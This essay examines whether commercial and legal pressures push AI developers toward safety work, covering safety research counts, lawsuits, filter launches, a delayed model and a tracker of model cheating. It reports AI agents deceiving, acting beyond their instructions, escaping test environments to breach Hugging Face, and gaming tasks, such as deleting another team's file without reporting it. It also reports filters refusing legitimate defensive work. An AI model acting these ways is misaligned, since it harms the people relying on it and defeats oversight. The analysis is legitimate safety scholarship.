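In the basic form of training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. The largest area of published safety research, training on human feedback, was therefore also one of the most useful commercially. This supports the complaint that companies may favour safety research that improves their products, which is narrower than the usual complaint that they move researchers onto preventing lawsuits.

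Delaney and colleagues also asked how each research area would benefit companies through reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness. They expected three areas to stay neglected without outside funding: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and AI that is safe by design.

Liability might discourage research on deceptive models. A company that builds a deceptive model in its laboratory and shows that the usual training fails to correct it has created evidence that it knew about the danger. If one of its products later deceives someone, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent. When harm comes from interactions between AI systems, it may be impossible to tell which developer caused it, so each has less reason to prevent it.

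But in one area, ordinary legal pressure has helped with severe risks. Research on making models forget things first attracted interest because of privacy law, especially the European right to have personal data erased. Researchers later applied the idea to knowledge of weapons and hacking. One method disrupts the parts of a model that represent a dangerous subject. It reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of guessing, with little loss of ability elsewhere.

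The survey is now out of date. It found no company papers on controlling possibly misaligned models, but by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both built monitors for their own coding agents. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to do more of this work if outside researchers showed it was promising.

### Newer counts of posts, staff and money

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may not be real, because the count missed many posts on the company's separate alignment blog. Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so publication counts probably overstate how much of their research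 is about safety.

The share looks much smaller when measured by staff. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly counted 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Olson described investment in safety roles as looking like "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. The count doesn't separate staff who work on bioweapon risks from those who work on teenagers' mental health.

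Recruitment has meanwhile shifted towards sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) report in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related roles grew in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. By March 2026, research accounted for 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Many of the new roles are for engineers who help customers put AI into their businesses.

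Research can fall as a share of a company's staff even as the number of researchers grows. If a company grows from 1,000 employees to 4,000 and from 100 researchers to 200, research falls from 10% of the staff to 5% while the number of researchers doubles. Denain and Hutcheson counted vacancies, not employees, and did not count safety roles separately. Their figures show that the companies want to sell more, but not that the new salespeople are replacing safety researchers.

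The limited spending information is also hard to divide between everyday harms and severe risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its non-profit foundation had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and planned to invest at least $1 billion of that within a year of March 2026. The resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI also has a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. The grants clearly address an everyday harm, but the much larger commitment covers both kinds of risk as well as medical research.

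### How the frontier frameworks scored

Frontier safety frameworks deal specifically with severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each of the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

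Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

Some of the lowest scores were for basic questions:

- Nine companies scored zero for plans to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%.
- Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A definition might give a maximum yearly probability of a disaster that kills 1,000 people.
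- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

It is hard to blame customers for the low governance scores. A company can appoint a risk officer, as banks have done for years, without taking anyone off research on bioweapons risks. Most companies had not adopted governance methods that others already used. The median score was 20%, and a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%.

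The scores for reducing risk fit the idea that commercial experience helps with some risks more than others. Amazon scored 74% for measures against model theft, the highest score in that category, partly because its framework describes encryption that its cloud business already provides. The highest scores were 40% for preventing misuse and 30% for preventing loss of control. The market for preventing loss of control is far less mature than the market for IT security.

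SaferAI scored what the companies had written, not what they did. A company would therefore score well for impressive promises even if it didn't keep them, and badly if it hadn't documented its good security. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored.

### The self-harm lawsuits

Lawsuits over self-harm are much clearer evidence that liability changes what engineers build. Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional or famous characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. The same week, the company announced a pop-up message directing users at risk to a suicide prevention line, changes to its models for minors, and a notice for anyone who had been chatting for an hour.

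Two families in Texas sued that December. Within days Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including product liability claims. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the US Constitution. More families sued in September. On October 29 the company said it would stop under-18s having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by November 25. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

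OpenAI also added protections after being sued. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls, which it launched on September 29. Parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT user was under 18, so that it could apply stricter settings.

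The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused every change. The Federal Trade Commission began questioning both companies about chatbots and children in September 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that October, and newspapers had covered the deaths prominently. OpenAI may also have planned some of the controls before the Raines sued. Still, Character.AI stopped offering conversations to a whole group of users, a costly step it had not taken before families sued.

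Little of this work would show up in a count of papers like the one by Strauss and colleagues.

### Whether the new work helps with severe risks

Much of this work has no obvious use against severe risks. Quiet hours on a teenager's account don't make it harder for an adult to get help making a dangerous virus, and estimating users' ages doesn't protect model weights from theft.

Some of the testing done for liability-driven guardrails could also help protect against severe risks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses simulated users to test its models for failures involving mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Ordinary tests fix the user's messages in advance, but a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, as a real one might. Developers could use the same method to test whether someone could extract weapons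 instructions over many messages, which the public tests of commercial filters did not cover.

OpenAI also said it could withdraw a model worldwide and return to an earlier version. It did this in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, too flattering. That was a product failure, but a developer would need the same ability if it discovered after release that a model was helping people make weapons.

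### The response to AI "nudification"

Anger over xAI's Grok chatbot grew in early January 2026, as users of the social network X got it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that the company was now charging for abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12.

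On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction applied to all users, including paying ones, and expanded a partial restriction introduced less than a week earlier.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also put pressure on the platforms where such pictures spread. It gave them until May 19, 2026 to set up a system for removing intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which gives them a reason to pay for tools that find copies of it.

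xAI's quick response didn't come from a large safety programme. In July the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company, and gave it an F for both current harms and existential safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest grades for current harms, and they were also the only companies of the nine to get better than an F for existential safety. If work on one kind of harm usually displaced work on the other, companies that did well on the first should tend to do badly on the second. The grades suggest instead that some companies put more effort into both, although they can't rule out a trade-off inside a particular company.

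### What the companies would have done otherwise

Finding out whether liability-driven work draws engineers away from severe-risk work requires knowing where the engineers came from, because the finished product would look the same either way. Suppose that OpenAI had assigned 30 engineers to parental controls in September 2025 because of the Raines' lawsuit. If they would otherwise have worked on shopping features, severe-risk work would have lost no one. If ten of them had come from a team that builds filters for weapons questions, it would have lost those ten unless OpenAI hired replacements.

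The marginal-dollar argument has the same uncertainty because it depends on what a company would have paid for without outside help. Published papers, job vacancies and framework scores don't show that. Staffing records from before and after each lawsuit would be better evidence, especially if they separated work on weapons and loss of control from work on ordinary harms.

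## What developers do when severe-risk safeguards cost them customers

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced several decisions in which protection against severe risks interfered with sales. These announcements are more useful than counts of papers or staff because each describes a specific choice and the reason for it. But they are also public relations, and some of the choices would have made sense for a company that cared only about money.

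### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal.

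The biology filter was very broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but its tests of the new model suggested that this might no longer be enough. In one test, Anthropic's new models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without having been trained for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

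A narrower filter is hard to build because medical research can look like an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The cyber filter had the same problem. A security tester hired by a bank to break into its network uses the same methods as a criminal, and a classifier that processes only the request can't verify the bank's permission. Anthropic planned to block such work until it had better ways to restrict it to trusted users. It also blocked many requests it considered low-risk, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The filter didn't cover fraud and scams, which are a far more common problem for banks than attacks on power grids.

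The filters seem to have been hard to bypass. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even with safeguards that were too broad. Waiting for a better biology filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Launching with the broad filter may therefore also have earned more than waiting. If a new model earns $100 million a week, 4% of it from biology and chemistry, blocking those subjects for eight weeks costs the developer $32 million. Delaying the whole model for eight weeks costs $800 million.

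Launching with no filter at all would have been cheaper still, provided that nothing went wrong.

### Nineteen days off the market

Within three days, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

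Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

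Customers thus lost some harmless coding help so that Anthropic could close a loophole that it did not think was dangerous but that had cost it 19 days of sales to the general public. When a government is prepared to take a model off the market, a developer has a commercial reason to guard against severe misuse, and to block too much rather than too little. This incentive applies before any catastrophe, so it does not depend on whether the developer could afford to pay the victims.

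### Complaints and adjustments

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts correct and mistaken triggers together, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the interruptions affect different users. If 3% of sessions involved professional biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them and no others, the overall rate would be only 3%, but biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

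Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. It changed them several times.

| Date | Change | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with three sets of classifiers | Triggers in under 5% of sessions; a less capable model answers most biology questions |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | More interruptions to routine coding |
| August 7 | Rewritten rules for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a less capable model, in Anthropic's tests |
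| Launch of Fable 5.1 | More precise cyber filter; users may look for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool |

The last two figures, 85% and 60%, measure how much less often the filters trigger, not how much more accurate they became. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, part of the cyber reduction came from letting customers use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. A filter triggers less often when its owner permits more, even if it is no better at telling attackers from defenders. The percentages are also given without a starting rate, so an 85% cut could take the share of affected sessions from 2% to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%.

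The August change most helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. It helped professional researchers much less, since the filter still caught questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. When Anthropic later announced support for scientists, it still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models. The company therefore removed the interruptions that annoyed ordinary customers but kept many that protected against a severe risk.

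Anthropic conceded more on data retention. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Some businesses want a supplier that stores none of their data. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a replacement, in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer normally does any human review. It planned to phase this in from the autumn, and until then it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention.

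Anthropic loosened a safeguard for paying customers before its replacement was ready. The risk may be small, since an established bank is an unlikely place to plan a biological attack. But if someone inside such a company misused the model, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to search.

### The filter against copying

Fable 5's third filter protects Anthropic's product from rivals, which can gain some of Fable 5's abilities by training a model on its answers, without paying for the original research. Anthropic gives a safety reason for the filter, which is that companies in authoritarian countries might copy its models and release the copies without safeguards. Both reasons are plausible, and the classifier sends flagged requests to the same less capable model in either case.

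If the copier were a rival with equally good safeguards, the safety argument against copying would be much weaker, but Anthropic would lose just as many sales.

Fable 5.1 also stops new accounts that connect software to the model from editing Claude's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, which is a known way to extract that reasoning. Anthropic expects to apply this restriction to all users with future models, which will break a few customers' software. The company again accepted some disruption to customers, but this time it also gained protection from competitors.

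According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. That could slow both a dangerous acceleration of AI research and a competitor.

Restrictions meant to prevent copying can make other safety work harder. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) supports the restrictions but notes that they keep users from seeing the model's full reasoning. A bank that wants to monitor its AI agents by reading their reasoning can therefore see less of it.

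### The biological-weapons filters that did not run

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models between May 2025 and April 2026. These contractors were not customers, so running the classifiers on their traffic would not have cost Anthropic any customers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

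Anthropic attributes the lapse in filtering to a setting on the traffic that was meant only for internal use, rather than to a decision to save money or avoid interrupting the contractors. The setting stopped the classifiers from blocking anything or recording what they would have blocked, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed during those 11 months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people attacked the models. Anthropic checked the remaining 62 by hand and found none that gave an attacker usable help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

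Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic traded safety for revenue, but the episode does suggest why commercial feedback is a poor way to find such failures. Customers complain within hours when a filter blocks too much, but they don't notice when it isn't running, and an attacker who notices won't report it. A developer that adjusted its filters mainly in response to complaints would keep making them more permissive and might never learn that one had stopped working.

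Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractors' traffic. Mowshowitz thinks the main worry, which Anthropic shares, is that there may be other gaps like this one. A developer could look for them by regularly sending a known dangerous request through every route to its models and checking that the filter stops it, though no customer would ask for this test.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

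OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and the other of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

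When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to offer. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

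The reported failures would also have been serious commercial defects. Suppose a bank asks an agent to reconcile two sets of accounts. The agent opens the payroll system without permission, changes a figure to make the totals match, and reports that it only compared the accounts. The bank could lose money, breach its employees' privacy and mislead its auditors. It would have even more reason to complain if it had bought the agent to work unsupervised.

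Deception and unauthorised actions are also among the main warning signs for loss of control. OpenAI may have shelved the model to prevent a catastrophe, to avoid selling a bad product, or both, and the announcement doesn't show which reason mattered more. Hobbhahn hopes for this situation, in which the safer model is also the better product. A model that faithfully served both its customers and weapon-makers would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

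Jain also said that OpenAI wanted model development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

### Pausing while rivals continue

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, warning in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* objects that a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders deciding both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. This leaves the decision about whether a pause is necessary to people who would lose sales from it.

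The argument about rivals is convenient for Anthropic, but it could still be right. It holds only if the rivals are less careful and gain influence while the careful company waits. A developer can believe both too easily, since every company in the race can say the same about the others.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the race. He argues in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks bipartisan anger over chatbots that harm children could lead to compulsory testing before release, at least for self-harm. If he is right, an ordinary harm that now creates demand for guardrails could help make testing for severe risks politically possible.

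Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would not begin the main training run for its next model until January. The company had planned to start in November, but wanted at least six more weeks to work on the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. In June, by contrast, the company had released a model with an overly broad filter rather than wait for a better one.

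*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up about half its lead.

The effect on safety may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, which doesn't apply to other companies. Still, six weeks of security work could be worth more than the postponement if it prevents someone from stealing the next model.

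Other parts of the announcement may matter more than the date:

- Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to projects that include alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as reported by Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

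The transfer is rare evidence about where safety staff come from. Anthropic moved these employees from work on making models more capable, not from ordinary guardrails. Before Fable 5's launch, it had also doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from various teams.

Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, and they rose on the news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise suggests that investors didn't expect the pause to be very expensive. Anthropic's existing models remained on sale throughout. The company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, so it had a reputation to repair.

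### Selling to people the developer has vetted

A developer can reduce the sales it loses to safeguards by finding out who its customers are. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with virology in a week, and one of them wants to make a weapon. A filter that blocks everyone stops the attacker but also turns away 999 researchers. If 900 of the researchers can prove who they are and what they work on, the developer can let them through and still block the attacker, along with only 99 researchers.

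Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives defenders access to some models with fewer cyber restrictions, and the company plans to add its most capable class of models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. Other restrictions still apply. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. OpenAI has similar plans for cyber defenders.

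Vetting lets developers sell the unrestricted product to a group of frustrated users. It can also preserve some sales in a crisis. On June 26, the government let a set of American organisations return to Mythos 5, several days before the general public regained access to Fable 5.

Vetting users is slow, and it favours people at well-known institutions. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations, so a qualified virologist in Nairobi would have had to use a weaker model. Vetting can also let in the wrong person, or an honest one whose password someone later steals. Many of the vendors that vetted Anthropic's 50,000 contractors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers the company worries about. A programme that gives access to the most dangerous abilities needs much better checks, which will cost more and turn away more honest applicants.

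### Motives

A decision is good evidence of a company's motives only if a company interested solely in profit would have decided differently. A company that cared only about its own survival could have chosen to use Fable 5's biology filter, as Anthropic did. The filter blocked paying customers who had not asked for such protection, but a disaster involving Fable 5 could have ruined Anthropic. In the earlier example, the filter cost $32 million. A company worth $500 billion would break even on that cost if the filter reduced its chance of ruin by about one in 16,000.

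Keeping a model off the market is not always a sacrifice either, because the developer can still benefit from using it internally. Anthropic's August risk report describes Model 2, an unreleased system that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company intends only for internal use. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

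Public announcements are also a biased sample. A company can expect some credit for delaying a model, but it would have little reason to disclose that it weakened a filter because a large customer threatened to leave. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the contractor failure, which was embarrassing and would have been hard for outsiders to discover.

It would be more revealing if a rival offered the same biology help without a filter. Anthropic's blocked customers could then switch to the rival, and the company would have to decide how many it was willing to lose.

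## Whether serious incidents change what buyers pay for

In early 2026, most customers who noticed severe-risk safeguards probably noticed them because a filter had interrupted their work. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents. If visible danger increases demand for safeguards, businesses should now be willing to pay for better containment and monitoring by AI developers, as well as filters on their own chatbots.

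### The demands on OpenAI

The first demands were for information. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted to know more about how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a rival, asked for a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned, posted 13 points to explore. The security company Penligent listed eight aspects of the attack that it said OpenAI had not disclosed.

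None of them was speaking as a customer. Michele Catasta, president of the coding platform Replit, came closer, but he talked about the industry preparing for more incidents, not about changing suppliers.

In its statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised stronger containment, monitoring and access controls during model development. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. OpenAI accepted that strict new controls on its systems would slow research, but only "while the vulnerabilities are patched", so at least that part of the response was temporary.

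Advice to buyers followed quickly. In *An AI Security Facepalm*, Forrester warned business leaders that a developer's testing could put other companies at risk long before the model's release. On July 27 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it, which shows that people with influence over budgets were paying attention, but not that they spent more.

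Even a worried buyer might not pay for a developer to take more precautions. A bank could spend an extra $1 million defending its own network, which would help against any attacker, or pay $1 million more for a model from a developer that isolates its tests better. The second choice would mostly protect other companies, and another developer's model could still attack the bank.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

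According to Fortune (2026), the way Hugging Face investigated the attack drew even more attention than the attack itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened, find the affected passwords and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the developers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

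In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had put Fable 5 back on sale with a stricter cyber filter only about two weeks earlier.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which it could run on its own computers without anyone else's filters. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company, which would have been a good reason to run the model in-house even if the commercial filters had allowed the work.

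The filters hindered the defenders, although Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. With GLM-5.2, it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack, but added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Simon Willison, a software developer, went further, concluding that the episode was the best evidence yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

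OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, this lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender".

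One result of a severe risk becoming visible was more demand for looser filters. That demand is reasonable from people defending a network, and vetting can give them access without giving it to everyone. But a company that applies on the day of an attack may get access too late. If it uses a model with public weights instead, the developer can't monitor how anyone uses that model.

### Gray Swan's cheating figures

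On December 1, Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, launched a public tracker that lets buyers compare models on some severe risks. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* classes this as a loss-of-control risk, one of four risk areas it calls catastrophic.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model's agent through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

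| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If a bank gave its agents 10,000 tasks a month and they cheated as often as in the test, it would have 80 cases of cheating a month with the best model and 6,280 with the worst. The bank can understand that difference even if it has no interest in AI takeover. It also can't judge a model by its developer, because the cheating rates of Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

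A deleted file may be a sign of a catastrophic risk because a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives this reasoning. The Hugging Face incident fits it, since OpenAI's models broke in while looking for the answers to a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, also cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

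A model with a low score may still cause problems. An average of 0.8% across 25 scenarios could mean the model never cheated in 24 and cheated in 20% of runs in the other. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. He told TechCrunch that a company planning to run a model with public weights would want to know whether it behaves reasonably by default. By Gray Swan's measure, many such models do not, and those from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating.

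They were also worse at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance of following the hidden instructions in at least one of 15 such attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is a risk for a company that follows Hugging Face's example by using its own model to analyse an attacker's logs, because the attacker could put instructions in the logs.

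### Safety effort as a thermostat

Supporters of the marginal-dollar argument, who think companies fund safety work only as far as it pays, also argue that safety effort works like a thermostat. After a frightening incident, companies put more effort into safety and governments pass stricter rules. Visible incidents then become rarer, people worry less, and effort falls again. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the incidents people see, but it may be far too low for the actual danger.

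The gap depends on how many incidents go unnoticed:

actual incidents = visible incidents ÷ share detected

Suppose a company tolerates ten visible incidents a year and adds protections until it reaches that number. If it detects half of all incidents, the actual total is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. If newer models are better at hiding what they do and the company detects only a tenth, the total is 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. The company sees ten incidents in both cases, so it has no reason to spend more in the second.

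The July incident became public partly because the victim, Hugging Face, was good at detecting intrusions and chose to disclose this one. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security team found the unusual activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement. A smaller company might never have noticed the attack, and customers would then have had less reason to worry.

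If the thermostat argument is right, a charity that pays to cut a company's visible incidents from 16 to 10 may only be replacing work that the company would soon have done itself. The charity could even do slight harm if the extra incidents would have persuaded governments to act while AI was still too weak to take over. People who accept this argument would rather fund political advocacy, so that good proposals are ready when a large warning comes. They also favour work that doesn't affect the number of warnings, such as research on how to verify a treaty.

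### Objections to the thermostat argument

Safety work can produce warnings as well as prevent them. When OpenAI reviewed its models' other activity after the July incident, it found that they had accessed a few more accounts on outside services, some during other tests. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* on further escapes that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed on the same day. Stokel-Walker described the British tests as exposing a growing problem of control in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Without the reviews and tests, the public would have had fewer warnings about models that were no safer.

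Some safety effort also came before any visible disaster. METR proposed scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic built its weapons classifiers without waiting for an attack. Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in November, though it followed several months of incidents and he may have been responding to all of them. The thermostat analogy may fit customers better than developers whose staff already worry about catastrophes.

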